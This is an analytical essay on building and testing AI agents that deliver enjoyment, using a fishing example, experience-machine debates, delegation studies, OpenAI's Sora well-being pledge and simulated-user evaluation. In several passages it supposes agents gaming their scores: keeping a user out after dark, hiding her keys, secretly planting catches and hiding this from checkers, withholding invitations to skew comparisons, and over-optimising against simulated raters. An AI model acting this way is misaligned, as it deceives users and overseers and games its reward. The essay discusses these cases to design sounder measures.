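An agent that counts trout ranks the fishmonger first, the pond second and the river third, and an agent that uses the process score reverses that order. The formula is crude, since Mara might like better odds than one in two. The agent would still need her own ratings to find out whether she enjoyed herself.

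The agent could also raise the process score in ways that Mara would hate. Every extra hour on the river adds 0.84, so the agent has a reason to keep her there after dark. Nguyen describes a ten-year-old who enjoyed beating his father at Monopoly so much that he slipped him cash to keep the game going whenever his father was about to lose. And if the score covered every kind of struggle, the agent could hide Mara's car keys and earn points while she looked for them. One remedy, based on Suits's word "voluntary", is to count only the obstacles she has agreed to and let her stop when she likes.

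It's harder to prevent the agent from staging the difficulty. Suppose it hires a diver to hide under the bank and put a trout on Mara's hook in three hours out of ten, chosen at random. She is doing the fishing and her chance each hour is 0.3, so the day scores 3.36, the same as the real river. But it makes no difference how well she fishes. The designer could multiply the score by a measure of that difference:

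influence = P(trout if she fishes well) − P(trout if she fishes badly)

On the river this might be 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, while with the diver it is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. The agent could then tell the diver to reward only good casts, at the same rates as the river. Mara's skill would matter as much as it does with wild trout, and the two days would again score the same.

Mara would mind having falsely believed that a wild trout took her fly, but the artificial obstacles are not themselves the problem. Game designers deliberately fit obstacles to players' abilities, and indoor climbers know that a person put the holds there. If Mara knew about the diver, she might happily treat the day as a silly game. The AI's designer could require her beliefs about the day to be true, but an AI that can hide a diver from Mara may be able to hide him from whoever checks.

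### A perfect imitation

If Mara never finds out about the diver, has she lost anything? Her ratings will be sincere and as high as they would have been on the river. Nozick's experience machine is an extreme version of the same case, with no river at all. In the same passage of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines a "result machine", which would produce in the world any result its user would have produced. Someone with both machines could have the experience of fishing and a real trout without having done anything. Nozick was most disturbed that such machines would live people's lives for them.

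Yudkowsky takes a similar view in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). The futurist Gregory Stock had told him that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery and be far more fun than research. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take them. He thinks a discovery has its full value only if it is real and someone takes joy in it. On this view, a miserable day of real fishing also falls short of that, so the agent can't satisfy Mara just by making sure the trout are wild.

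Hedonists have several replies. Some argue that a preference for reality doesn't show that reality is better for the person who has it, because people can want things that do them no good. Another reply is that contact with reality usually leads to pleasure, so we learn to value it for its own sake, even in imaginary cases where it brings no extra pleasure. People may also refuse the machine because they can't help worrying that it will break down, even though Nozick asks them to assume that it won't.

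Felipe De Brigard tested a further reply, that people refuse simply because they prefer the life they are used to. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), he reversed the choice by asking participants to imagine that they had been in a machine all along and to say whether they wanted to leave. 46% chose to stay when told nothing about their real lives, 87% when told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and half when told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

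So people refuse to enter the machine partly because they prefer what they are used to. But status quo bias can't be the whole explanation, because 54% of those who knew nothing about their real lives wanted to exchange a familiar life for an unknown one. Some may have been curious, but others presumably cared about living in the real world.

Dan Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Responses were almost evenly split, and Weijers concluded that the case gave no strong evidence for or against theories that only experience matters. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that people were more willing to take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences than to be connected to a machine, which suggests that some of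 the resistance is to the physical connection.

These experiments don't settle what is good for people, and an agent doesn't need to know what most people would choose. If Mara defines her goal purely as enjoyment, the diver doesn't make her enjoyment any less. But she asked to go fishing, and if she would rather catch nothing than have someone put a trout on her hook, an agent that hires the diver has replaced her request with one that is easier to fulfil.

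### What would be left to do

The same question arises for a whole society if AI becomes able to solve most of its problems. Suits answers it in *The Grasshopper* by imagining a utopia where technology meets every practical need. As Nguyen puts it, people there would either play games or be bored out of their minds.

In essays from 2008 and 2009, Yudkowsky gave the name "fun theory" to the study of what would make such a future worth living in. He argued that people would still want challenges and would want to live by their own strength. The later essay *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?* accepts that an AI could "easily destroy all the value in the future" by giving everyone everything they ask for. It suggests that a good future would let people make real decisions and mistakes, but would end senseless death and the bad luck that turns a moment's carelessness into a catastrophe.

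One reader of the essay proposed that a superintelligent AI should think like a game developer, predicting how difficult each person wants her goals to be and adjusting the world so that she can reach them with a satisfying amount of effort. This might work well for hobbies, but if Mara's sister were ill, Mara would not want the AI to make a doctor's appointment satisfyingly hard to get. The reader also hoped for a world that "still feels like we've fought for our achievements", but an AI could produce that feeling by staging the achievements.

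Openly designed challenges would avoid the deception but might not replace everything people had lost. Another reader pointed out that a problem can be more absorbing when a lot depends on it. A crossword is fun even though its setter already knows the answers, but a medical researcher might feel differently about spending ten years on a cure that an AI could have given her within hours.

### When Mara just wants the trout

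That researcher would probably still want patients to have the cure at once. The same reader distinguished between problems people tackle because they want the solution and problems they tackle for fun, and said that no sane person would refuse to push a button that eliminated cancer. Most requests to an agent are also for results. When Mara asks for the cheapest train to the coast, she wants to know which train it is and has no interest in searching the timetables.

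A person can want different things from the same activity. On Thursday, Mara has guests coming for dinner and wants trout to eat, so the agent should call the fishmonger. If she has bet her sister that she can catch a trout, she has to catch it herself, but she would be delighted to do it in the first five minutes. On Saturday she wants to spend hours fishing and might not mind coming home with nothing. An agent could count the trout for the first request and check who caught them for the second, but it would need something like the process score for the third.

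Whether the result can stand in for the activity also depends on the person. Mara's sister finds rivers tedious but loves spending an afternoon cooking, so she would be glad to buy fish from the fishmonger but annoyed by a ready meal. Someone may also want only part of an activity. Mara enjoys choosing a fly but not buying a fishing licence.

The agent could find out whether Mara values the fishing itself by asking, "I can have trout delivered by noon. Would you still want to go?" People often reveal that they value an activity by refusing an easier way to get its result, as a marathon runner would refuse a ride to the finish line. But Mara's answer could mislead the agent. She might accept the delivery because she is tired on Friday night and regret it in the morning, or refuse it because she likes to think of herself as someone who catches her own dinner. The agent should also ask about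 parts of the day separately, since she might want it to buy the licence and look up the trains but leave the flies to her.

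## What happens to enjoyment when AI takes over part of a task

An agent that buys Mara's fishing licence and leaves the flies to her divides the work according to what she enjoys. Researchers have started to test such divisions by giving people the same job and varying how much of it an AI does. Most of the experiments involve writing, since a chatbot can take over any stage of it.

### Approving a story

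Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, asked 285 students to write two 1,000-word stories in sessions of 105 minutes. On the first day everyone wrote without AI. On the second day they used ChatGPT 3.5, and the researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working:

- Human Confirmation: ChatGPT thought of the story, outlined it, drafted it and edited it. The student could accept or reject the results but had instructions not to add any ideas.
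- Human Creativity: The student thought of the story and outlined it alone. ChatGPT then did the drafting and editing, with the student accepting or rejecting the results.
- Copilot: The student and ChatGPT worked together at every stage.

On the second day, the students who only approved ChatGPT's work were less satisfied with the writing process than the other two groups. They rated the flexibility of the process 5.10 on the first day and 4.31 on the second, on a scale from 1 to 7, and neither of the other groups' ratings fell by a similar amount. In essays they wrote afterwards, they expressed less pride in their stories. One student felt "super removed from the content of the story".

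They didn't save time in exchange, because completion times did not differ significantly between the three designs. Students overall reported finishing 36.2% faster than on the first day, but some of that may be due to practice, since the story without AI always came first.

The evidence on satisfaction is weaker than these results suggest. Hosanagar and Ahn also compared how much each group's ratings had changed since the first day, to account for some students being easier to please than others. By that measure, the groups did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, in satisfaction or flexibility. The flexibility question asked whether the process let students achieve what they wanted, so students who were forbidden to add ideas had little reason to say yes. The finding about pride comes from a language model's coding of the essays for ten themes, and the result falls just short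 of statistical significance after a correction for testing all ten.

The stories themselves may also have disappointed the students. Raters found the approved stories slightly less interesting than the ones the same students had written alone (4.72 against 4.96 out of 7), and students called ChatGPT's writing "generic" and "flat". ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, and a newer one might write stories that people are happy to approve. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the differences in satisfaction to persist with better models, because people want to use their own judgement and feel that the work is theirs. That seems plausible for pride in the work, but less so for disappointment with a flat story.

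### The IKEA effect

Hosanagar and Ahn compare the students' dissatisfaction to the IKEA effect, which Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely described in 2012 and named after the company whose customers assemble their own furniture. People value things more when they have helped to make them, especially if they finish the job. *Subjective task load and psychological ownership in generative AI collaborative music creation* applies the idea to programs that produce a complete piece of music at one click. Its hypothesis is that users put in too little effort to feel that the music is theirs.

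Time spent can't explain the results of the story experiment, because all three groups spent about the same amount. The main difference was who had the ideas. In 80.2% of the essays from the approval group, the student said the AI had come up with the initial idea, while 77.7% of those in the Human Creativity group said they had come up with it themselves. The Human Creativity and Copilot groups expressed similar amounts of pride, even though the Human Creativity group left the drafting to ChatGPT, so students apparently didn't need to write every sentence to be proud of a story.

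People tend to value a product more when they assembled it themselves, which is called the IKEA effect, but they may not have enjoyed the assembly. Mara might spend a frustrating afternoon building a bookcase and then love it for ten years. An agent optimizing for her rating of the bookcase would leave the assembly to her, whereas one that messaged her during the afternoon to ask how much she was enjoying herself would learn to hire someone.

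Merely believing that an AI did the work can also make a task feel less meaningful. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment in which labelling slogans as AI-made slightly reduced how meaningful people found a task and had a larger effect on their effort. The slogans were the same with or without the label, and the participants did not use an AI themselves, so neither worse slogans nor having less to do can explain these effects.

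### When copying is more fun

People can also enjoy a task more when an AI does it for them. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes an experiment in which about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management did two writing tasks similar to their everyday work. For the first task, some wrote alone, some used an AI to develop their own ideas, and some copied and pasted the AI's answer.

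Compared with writing alone, copying from the AI reduced people's sense that the text was theirs by nearly 20%. It also reduced their confidence in their own ability and their sense that the work was meaningful by nearly 10%. But their enjoyment of the task and satisfaction with the result rose by as much as 29%. People who developed their own ideas with the AI felt about as much ownership, confidence and meaning as those who wrote alone.

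This experiment and the story experiment made different comparisons, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The professionals who copied had an easier time than people writing without AI, while the students who only approved ChatGPT's work were less satisfied than other students using ChatGPT. The tasks also differed. Someone who pastes in an answer to a routine work request gets rid of a chore in a few minutes. The students had up to 105 minutes to make up a story, and those who only approved ChatGPT's work didn't get to make it up themselves.

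For the second task, all the professionals wrote alone. Those who had copied from the AI in the first task reported much less enjoyment than before, and were 21% less satisfied with the result than people who had written both texts alone. Using the AI to develop their own ideas prevented this drop.

Suppose Mara would rate each letter 5 if she wrote them all herself. If copying the first raises its rating by 29%, to 6.45, and she then rates the second 21% below 5, at 3.95, the total is 10.4. That is slightly more than the 10 she would have given two letters of her own. But if she writes a third letter alone and also rates it 3.95, the total is 14.35 instead of 15. Whether copying raises her total therefore depends on how long the drop lasts. The experiment took 20 to 30 minutes, so it can't show whether people would have recovered by the next morning.

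*Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026) supports the finding about meaning. Among its 408 participants, using AI reduced the sense of meaning and ownership, though less so for people who were satisfied with their jobs. But meaning and enjoyment moved in opposite directions when the professionals copied, so a loss of meaning is not good evidence that people enjoyed the task less.

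### Going back to work without AI

In 2025 Suqing Wu and colleagues published four experiments with more than 3,500 people, which some headlines presented as evidence that AI makes workers bored. As Braun (2025) describes in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, participants did two tasks, such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a subordinate's performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task only, while others did both without help.

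According to the researchers' summary, published by the American Association for Physician Leadership as *Research*, people became less motivated and more bored when they moved from a task with AI to a different one without it. Across the experiments, intrinsic motivation, the desire to do something for its own sake, fell by an average of 11%, and boredom rose by an average of 20%. Both stayed fairly steady among people who worked without AI throughout. These changes appeared when people had to work without the AI, so they don't show that people were bored while using it.

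The researchers suggest that AI takes away the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the most stimulating. They found that people felt less in control while working with AI and regained that feeling when they worked alone. But if losing control caused the boredom, people should have become less bored when they regained it. A simpler explanation is that working alone feels worse after the ease of working with AI. Penn State's results fit this explanation well, because the people who had found the first task easiest were the ones who disliked going back.

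If contrast is the cause, the order of the tasks matters. Wu and colleagues recommend doing demanding work alone at the start of the day and AI-assisted tasks later. Mara's agent could let her finish the birthday card she wants to write herself before offering to deal with her emails.

In education, by contrast, *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which students were more motivated with AI-assisted teaching than with conventional teaching. Tutoring can make a task feel manageable without doing it for the student, because a good tutor explains a step and then lets her take it.

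### Being in charge of a robot

In an older experiment, Kim, Hazlett and colleagues studied picking things up, which most people do only for the result (*On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*). The ten participants had spinal cord injuries, and most could not grasp any of six everyday objects without help. Over three weeks they learned to fetch the objects with a robot arm. One randomly chosen group steered the arm themselves, telling it to move left, tilt down and so on. The other group clicked on an object on a screen, and the arm fetched it automatically.

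The automatic group needed fewer commands but was no more satisfied. On a questionnaire, participants rated the arm's effect on their competence, adaptability and self-esteem from −3 to +3. The automatic group averaged 2.00, and the people who steered averaged 2.19. In interviews, participants said they could benefit from the automatic mode but had liked being in charge.

With only ten people, the difference of 0.19 could easily be chance, and the automatic group scored higher on self-esteem. The questionnaire also measured the arm's effect on people's lives rather than whether they enjoyed using it. *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), the journal version of the study, draws the safer conclusion that making the job much easier did not make people correspondingly more satisfied.

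People who steered the arm also had a skill to improve. They cut their average time and number of commands over the three weeks, and by the end they took about as long as the automatic group.

The two groups seemed to react differently to difficulties. Having to click more was more strongly associated with lower satisfaction in the automatic group (a correlation of −0.90) than among those who steered (−0.30). Kim and colleagues conclude that people are less tolerant of a machine's poor performance than of their own. These correlations come from a handful of people, but the idea is plausible. Mara might laugh about missing a train because she misread the timetable, but be furious if the agent had misread it.

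### What people want to hand over

Surveys cover many more tasks than these experiments do. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about tasks from their own jobs. The workers first considered how much they enjoyed a task and whether they feared losing their job. They then rated how much they would want an AI to do the task for them completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

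The average answer was above 3 for 46.1% of the 844 tasks. The most common reason for wanting to hand over a task, given in 69.38% of the favourable responses, was to free up time for more valuable work. Other reasons were that the task was repetitive (46.6%) or stressful (25.5%). Few tasks provoked strong feelings either way. The average was at least 4 for 7.11% of tasks and 2 or less for 6.16%.

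Developers don't necessarily build what these workers want. When Shao and colleagues matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks in their survey, 41.0% of the matches involved tasks that workers had little desire to automate. Developers could not have learned what workers wanted from usage data either, because the ten occupations most eager for automation accounted for only 1.26% of the use of the chatbot Claude in the period studied.

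Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, asked 202 workers what 171 tasks meant to them, with questions about creativity, contentment, freedom and relationships. They then had GPT-4o imitate the workers and rate 10,131 tasks. Using an index based on patents, they compared tasks that AI could plausibly do or greatly speed up with tasks it was less likely to affect.

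The tasks that AI could do, such as an art director sketching a basic layout, scored higher for happiness, creativity and freedom. The other tasks scored higher for emotional awareness, meeting people in person and building relationships. These results go against the common expectation that AI will take over the drudgery and leave people the interesting work.

But the differences may be small, since the researchers counted any difference above a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. When they used only the human ratings, six of the seven differences remained, but the one for creativity disappeared. The index also measures what AI might do, so the study does not show that workers have lost the tasks they enjoy.

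Workers and developers also disagreed about how an AI should behave. Workers preferred straightforward, tolerant and practical systems, while the 197 developers in the survey leaned towards polite, strict and imaginative ones. They differed most on straightforwardness versus politeness, by about 1.6 points on the five-point scale. Both groups wanted systems that adapt to the individual. Someone who enjoys coming up with ideas may not want an imaginative assistant, but might welcome one that checks her figures.

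### Dividing the work by steps

A single task can contain some steps that a person enjoys and others that she would happily give away. Suppose Mara is planning her crossing to the island, and compares how much she would enjoy each step with whatever else she would do in that time:

| Step | Enjoyment if Mara does it |
|---|---|
| Choosing a route on the map | +3 |
| Working out the tides | +2 |
| Comparing ferry fares | −1 |
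| Filling in the booking forms | −3 |

Suppose a woman would get 1 point of enjoyment from planning a whole trip herself and 0 from handing all the planning to an AI agent. If the agent asks only whether she wants it to plan the trip, she will say she doesn't much mind. But she would get 5 points if she did the first two steps and the agent did the rest.

The steps also affect one another. Working out the tides for a route she chose might be worth 2 points, but checking them for a route the agent chose might feel like homework. The story experiment supports leaving the early choices to the person, because students who had come up with the idea and outline could hand over the drafting and still feel proud. Similarly, *From AI dependence to reflective collaboration* reports that students who used AI for their studies said the work still felt like theirs if they had set the goals, judged what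 the AI produced, revised it in their own voice and could explain the result.

Later choices can matter too. The Copilot students shared every stage with ChatGPT and were about as satisfied as those who had started alone. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites research in which employees found their work more satisfying when they made decisions with the AI and remained accountable for the outcome. If Mara loves polishing sentences but never knows what to write about, the agent should suggest topics and leave the polishing to her.

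An AI helping Mara write a birthday speech for her sister should probably wait until she asks before offering suggestions. If she sees a finished speech before she has thought of anything to say, she may find it hard to come up with a different one. Hosanagar and Ahn suggest that people anchor on an AI's first suggestion, and stories by different students were more alike in the Copilot group than in the group that had outlined alone.

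### How to ask

A question can easily confuse what someone wants with what a task requires. To find out how much human involvement workers desired, Shao and colleagues asked how much collaboration with the AI "would be needed to complete this task effectively". Answers ranged from none to essential, and the most common level was the middle one, an equal partnership, for 45.2% of the occupations. But Mara might answer that the agent needs no help with the tide tables and still want to do them herself, so the agent should ask which parts she would miss.

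Mara may not know until she has tried it both ways. The professionals who copied an answer could report that they enjoyed it, but they did not yet know how they would feel about the next task. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), users of a robot arm adjusted for themselves how much it helped them. All 17 participants, four of whom had spinal cord injuries, settled on a level of assistance without having to explain whether they cared more about speed, effort or being in charge. Mara's agent could give her a similar control and let her change the setting during a task.

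Ranjit and colleagues propose dividing software into stages, such as brainstorming, structuring and polishing, and letting people switch the AI on or off for each one. People could also mark a stage "I want to do this part myself", which would limit the AI to suggestions or feedback. For creative stages, the software could ask for a rough sketch before showing any suggestions. The researchers present these as ideas to test and list questions for experiments to answer, including whether people enjoy starting a draft more than editing the AI's.

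Too many questions would spoil the benefit of having an agent. Mara could set a default for each kind of task and change it when she likes. If she always does the tides herself, the agent can stop offering, but it shouldn't assume she will want to do them when she is ill.

### When to hand over everything

Full delegation makes sense when Mara wants only the result and wouldn't miss any of the steps. Hosanagar and Ahn suggest their approval-only design might suit routine, repetitive tasks that give people no personal satisfaction. The professionals' enjoyment of copying supports this, at least for the task itself.

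But approving things is also work. The students who only approved ChatGPT's output gave up the creative part of the task without saving much time, and few people would choose to do the remaining part for fun. If the agent shows Mara four versions of a booking form and asks her to confirm each field, she might as well fill it in herself. It would be better for the agent to complete the whole form and ask her only about things that are expensive or hard to undo.

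The agent also has to be good at the job. If Kim and colleagues are right that people are harder on a machine's mistakes than on their own, an error-prone agent could turn a slightly boring chore into an infuriating one. Mara also won't get better at a job she never does. That doesn't matter for booking forms, but it could matter for the tides if she hopes to sail to the island one day without the agent.

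## Testing whether a system has delivered enjoyment

Suppose Mara has kept the tide tables for herself, handed over the booking forms and rated the agent's Saturdays 8 out of 10 on average. That average doesn't show that the agent has improved her Saturdays, because she may have enjoyed them just as much before. The agent may also have learned to raise her ratings without giving her a better day. To find out whether it works, she needs to compare these Saturdays with ones it didn't plan, using measures that nobody used to train it.

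### A test for one person

A comparison condition is what people get instead of the thing under test. Mara wants to know whether to keep the agent, so she should compare its plans with her own rather than with an empty day at home, which almost any boat trip might beat. Every Wednesday she tosses a coin to decide who plans that Saturday. If she used the agent only in weeks when she felt energetic, her good mood would make its plans look better than they were.

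She should count each day according to the coin flip, whatever happens afterward. If she gives up on the agent's plan at noon and goes home, the day still counts as one of the agent's Saturdays, because leaving out such days would exclude the ones the agent planned worst.

On the Saturday, her phone prompts her at three random times to rate how much she is enjoying herself, and on Sunday it prompts her to rate the whole day. She should also rate Wednesday evening, because she may enjoy the planning. The momentary and remembered ratings may differ, so before she sees the results she has to decide which will count for more. Otherwise she could pick whichever favoured the agent. A month later she rates the day again without looking at her photographs. By then, a good dessert just before the journey home should have less influence on her rating.

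Mara gives up nothing by saying she would repeat the day, so the test should also offer her a real choice, such as between another day like it and £30 to spend on something else. But people can keep choosing something out of habit. The Hamilton Project (2026) describes a field experiment in which paying people to use social media less reduced their use, even after the payments ended. It estimates that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for about a third of social media use. Mara should therefore choose several days ahead, rather than on Saturday morning when the agent's suggestion is already on her phone.

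How many Saturdays she needs depends on how much her ratings vary anyway:

Saturdays of each kind ≈ 16 × (standard deviation of ratings / difference to detect)²

If Mara's ratings have a standard deviation of 2 and the agent's days are 2 points better, she needs 16 Saturdays of each kind, or about seven months, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they are only 1 point better, she needs 64 of each, or nearly two and a half years, and by then both she and the agent will have changed. A company with thousands of users could get an answer much faster by randomly choosing who gets the agent, but the average result might not apply to her.

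The agent must also have no influence over the comparison days. Otherwise, it could widen the gap without planning better Saturdays, for instance by failing to pass on invitations from Mara's sister in the weeks when Mara does the planning.

### OpenAI's test for Sora

OpenAI said it would judge its video app Sora by its effect on users' lives as a whole. Altman wrote in *Sora 2* that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their lives were better than they would have been without the app. Otherwise OpenAI would make significant changes, and if it couldn't fix the problem it would "discontinue offering the service". OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), published at the launch on 30 September, also promised to poll users periodically on their well-being.

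This is a demanding test for something people use for fun. Someone who laughed at the videos for a week and then forgot them had a good time, but would hardly say Sora had improved her life. Altman also wrote that OpenAI would help people who just wanted to "doom scroll and be angry", and the app could give them that without making their lives better.

A survey could show whether most users felt that their lives were better, which is all the pledge literally requires, but not whether they were right. For example, a user who spent the winter making videos with her friends has to guess whether she would otherwise have seen those friends more often or less often.

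OpenAI would also have to ask the people who had left. Suppose 100 people start using the app, 60 leave, and 30 of the remaining 40 say their lives are better. That is 75% of the people who stayed, but 30% of those who started. Depending on how the 60 who left would answer, the true share could be anything from 30% to 90%. Sora would pass only if at least 21 of those 60 also said "better".

The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Sora app grew to about a million users and then fell to around 500,000. RCTV reports that only 1% of users remained after 30 days. That figure comes third-hand from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, so it deserves some caution, but if it is roughly right, a survey of current users would have missed almost everyone who had tried the app.

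OpenAI could have run a better test, because people initially needed an invitation to use Sora. It could have drawn lots for the invitations and, six months later, asked everyone in the draw how their lives were going. It would then have compared everyone it invited, including those who never installed the app or soon deleted it, with everyone it did not invite. If half of the invited people installed Sora and the invited group was on average 1 point happier than the other group on a 100-point scale, the app would have added about 2 points for those who installed it, assuming that the invitation had no effect on people who didn't install it.

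The random draw should pick groups of friends rather than individuals. Hautau (2026), in *Social media use is tied to well-being*, reports a finding by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that many young people use social media platforms only because others do, and wish the platforms did not exist. Such a person might feel left out if her friends had Sora and she did not, but be happiest if nobody in the group had it. An experiment that took the app away from one person at a time would then make it appear to relieve loneliness that it had caused.

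Even a perfect draw would not show that *most* users were better off. An average gain of 0.2 points could mean that everyone gained 0.2, or that a tenth of users gained 11 while everyone else lost 1. The experiment can measure the average because it compares groups, but nobody can observe the same person both with and without the app. OpenAI would have needed both a survey of everyone who had started, to count the people who felt better off, and the draw, to check whether that feeling was plausible.

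OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, six days before the app's first users reached six months of use. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), the company wanted to narrow its focus and was short of computing power, which Sora used heavily. Altman said, "It's always about compute," in an interview quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. The Decoder adds that the app cost about a million dollars a day and that some people inside OpenAI feared its low-quality videos would damage the brand.

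Two reports suggest a motive closer to the pledge. The Next Web claims in its headline that OpenAI closed Sora because people could not stop scrolling, but in the article it attributes the closure to the demand for computing power. In *Altman reveals why Sora is coming to an end*, Çelebi (2026) writes that Altman wanted to avoid the addictive features that would have made the app profitable, but does not quote him saying so. Neither report claims that Sora had failed the six-month test.

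OpenAI does not appear to have published results for the test or the well-being polls. The app stayed open until 26 April, so its earliest users could have answered the question. But downloads peaked in November, according to RCTV, and nobody who joined then had the app for six months. The result would now be hard to reconstruct, since OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* says that the company will permanently delete the data from people's use of the app.

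### Paying people to stop

Researchers can create the missing comparison for a service people already use by paying some of them to give it up. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked Facebook users how much money they would want for deactivating their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They randomly chose whom to pay from those who would accept about $100 or less. Those who deactivated watched more television alone and spent more time with family and friends. They knew less about the news and held less polarised views, and their subjective well-being improved. After the experiment, they continued to use Facebook less and valued it less than before.

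*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports two much larger experiments from before the 2020 election. In each, one group deactivated for six weeks and the other for only the first week, so both groups consisted of people willing to deactivate. The longer break from Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and the longer break from Instagram improved it by 0.041. Even the larger effect is small and would move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 52nd percentile. Exploratory analysis suggested that the benefit came mainly from people over 35 on Facebook and women under 25 on Instagram.

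Very few of the people invited took part. PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out* (2025) reports that Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users and that 19,857 of them, less than 0.2%, ended up in the main analysis. On Instagram it was 15,585 out of 2.6 million, or 0.6%. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable but doesn't make them typical of everyone else. People who love the app may refuse to give it up for the money on offer, while those who already wanted to quit may be glad to be paid for it.

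Payment also matters because people often ignore instructions. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments with more than 870 people in which researchers told some participants to limit their social media use to 30 or 60 minutes a day. Their mental health did not improve, but the vast majority went over the limit. The experiments are good evidence that telling people to cut down doesn't help, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if people did cut down.

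Deactivation experiments measure how people feel with and without a service, not whether they enjoy using it. Someone may laugh at every video and still feel slightly better after a month without them because she spent the time with her friends. She would still have enjoyed the videos, but she would have a good reason to stop watching them.

Findings about Facebook also cast doubt on using people's choices as the deciding measure. Sunstein told Hautau that people are happier, less anxious and less depressed after a month off Facebook, yet want about $85 to stay off for another month. The reason might be habit or the fear of being the only one to leave. Either way, Mara might keep choosing an agent even if she enjoyed the Saturdays it planned less than the ones she planned herself.

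A company could run the same kind of experiment with Mara's agent by paying some regular users to plan their own Saturdays for two months. The first few weekends might go badly just because the users were out of practice, so the experiment would have to last long enough for them to get used to planning again. Mara could use the results to decide whether to give up her agent, but her sister couldn't use them to decide whether to get one, because losing an agent you rely on is different from never having had one.

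Trials of chatbots have mostly compared one version with another. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of talking to a ChatGPT-like assistant and to different kinds of conversation. It found no overall differences between the conditions. People who chose to use the assistant more had worse psychosocial outcomes, but loneliness may have led them to talk to it more. Like the four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI, this one had no group that went without AI.

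### Language models as stand-ins for users

Experiments with people take weeks and participants can drop out, so developers often use simulated users instead. A language model can play these users thousands of times overnight. To test a travel plan, developers might tell the model to play a woman who loves cold water and hates queues, show it the plan and ask for a score from 0 to 10. For recommendations, the model might choose from a list and rate each item. In a conversation, it writes the user's side and updates a mood score after each reply.

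Peisong Wang and colleagues used such scores for training in *RLVER* (2025), short for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards. A simulated user with a particular personality and problem talks to a chatbot, and the resulting emotion score serves as the chatbot's reward. The training raised the score of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 13.3 to 79.2 on a benchmark that also uses simulated users. "Verifiable" here means that a program can produce the score consistently, not that anyone has checked it against a person's feelings.

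The benchmark's designers reported that its emotion scores correlated strongly with ratings on a psychotherapy questionnaire about whether someone feels understood. This suggests the scores measure something like empathy. But no real person was seeking support in those conversations, so nobody could say firsthand how the chatbot made them feel.

A 2024 study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues provides better evidence of agreement with real people. They interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered questions from a large social survey as each person. The model matched people's answers about 85% as well as they matched their own answers two weeks later. If Mara repeated her own answers 80% of the time, a simulated Mara of that quality would match her 68% of the time. Her own consistency is a fair benchmark because no simulation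 can be expected to predict her answers better than she repeats them. However, this part of the study covered attitudes and behaviour, not whether someone would enjoy a particular afternoon.

A high correlation can also hide the mistakes that matter most to a planner. Suppose a simulated Mara and the real one rate four days:

| Day | Real Mara | Simulated Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping centre | 1 | 2 |
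| Car museum | 2 | 1 |
| Boat trip | 8 | 9 |
| Swim | 9 | 8 |

The correlation is 0.96 because the simulation separates good days from bad ones. But it gets both close comparisons wrong, and an agent that used it to find the best day would book the boat trip instead of the swim. A useful check compares the simulation's predictions of Mara's ratings with the average rating from other people. If the predictions are no more accurate than that average, the simulation captures what people tend to like but nothing specific to Mara.

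A more basic problem is that a simulated user only reads about the day. It doesn't get cold in the ferry queue, so an agent can raise its score by describing the same queue more attractively. An agent trained on these scores is likely to learn to do so. This is a form of over-optimisation, and testing the agent with the same simulated user would not reveal it.

Simulated users can still save people a lot of work if developers correct their scores. Suppose a simulated user gives 1,000 plans an average score of 8.1. The developers pick 50 at random for real people to try, and those people's ratings are on average 1.4 points lower than the simulated ones for the same plans. The best estimate for all 1,000 plans is then 6.7. The developers need fewer trials with real people than they would without the simulation, as long as its scores rise and fall roughly in line with people's. They would have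 to repeat the check after training the agent further, since it might have found new ways to get high scores from the simulation.

### What benchmarks check

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing systems. Most benchmarks for personal requests check things a computer can verify. *TravelPlanner*, which Jian Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives an agent a travel request and checks whether its itinerary stays within the budget and follows other rules. A plan could pass every check even if nobody would enjoy the trip.

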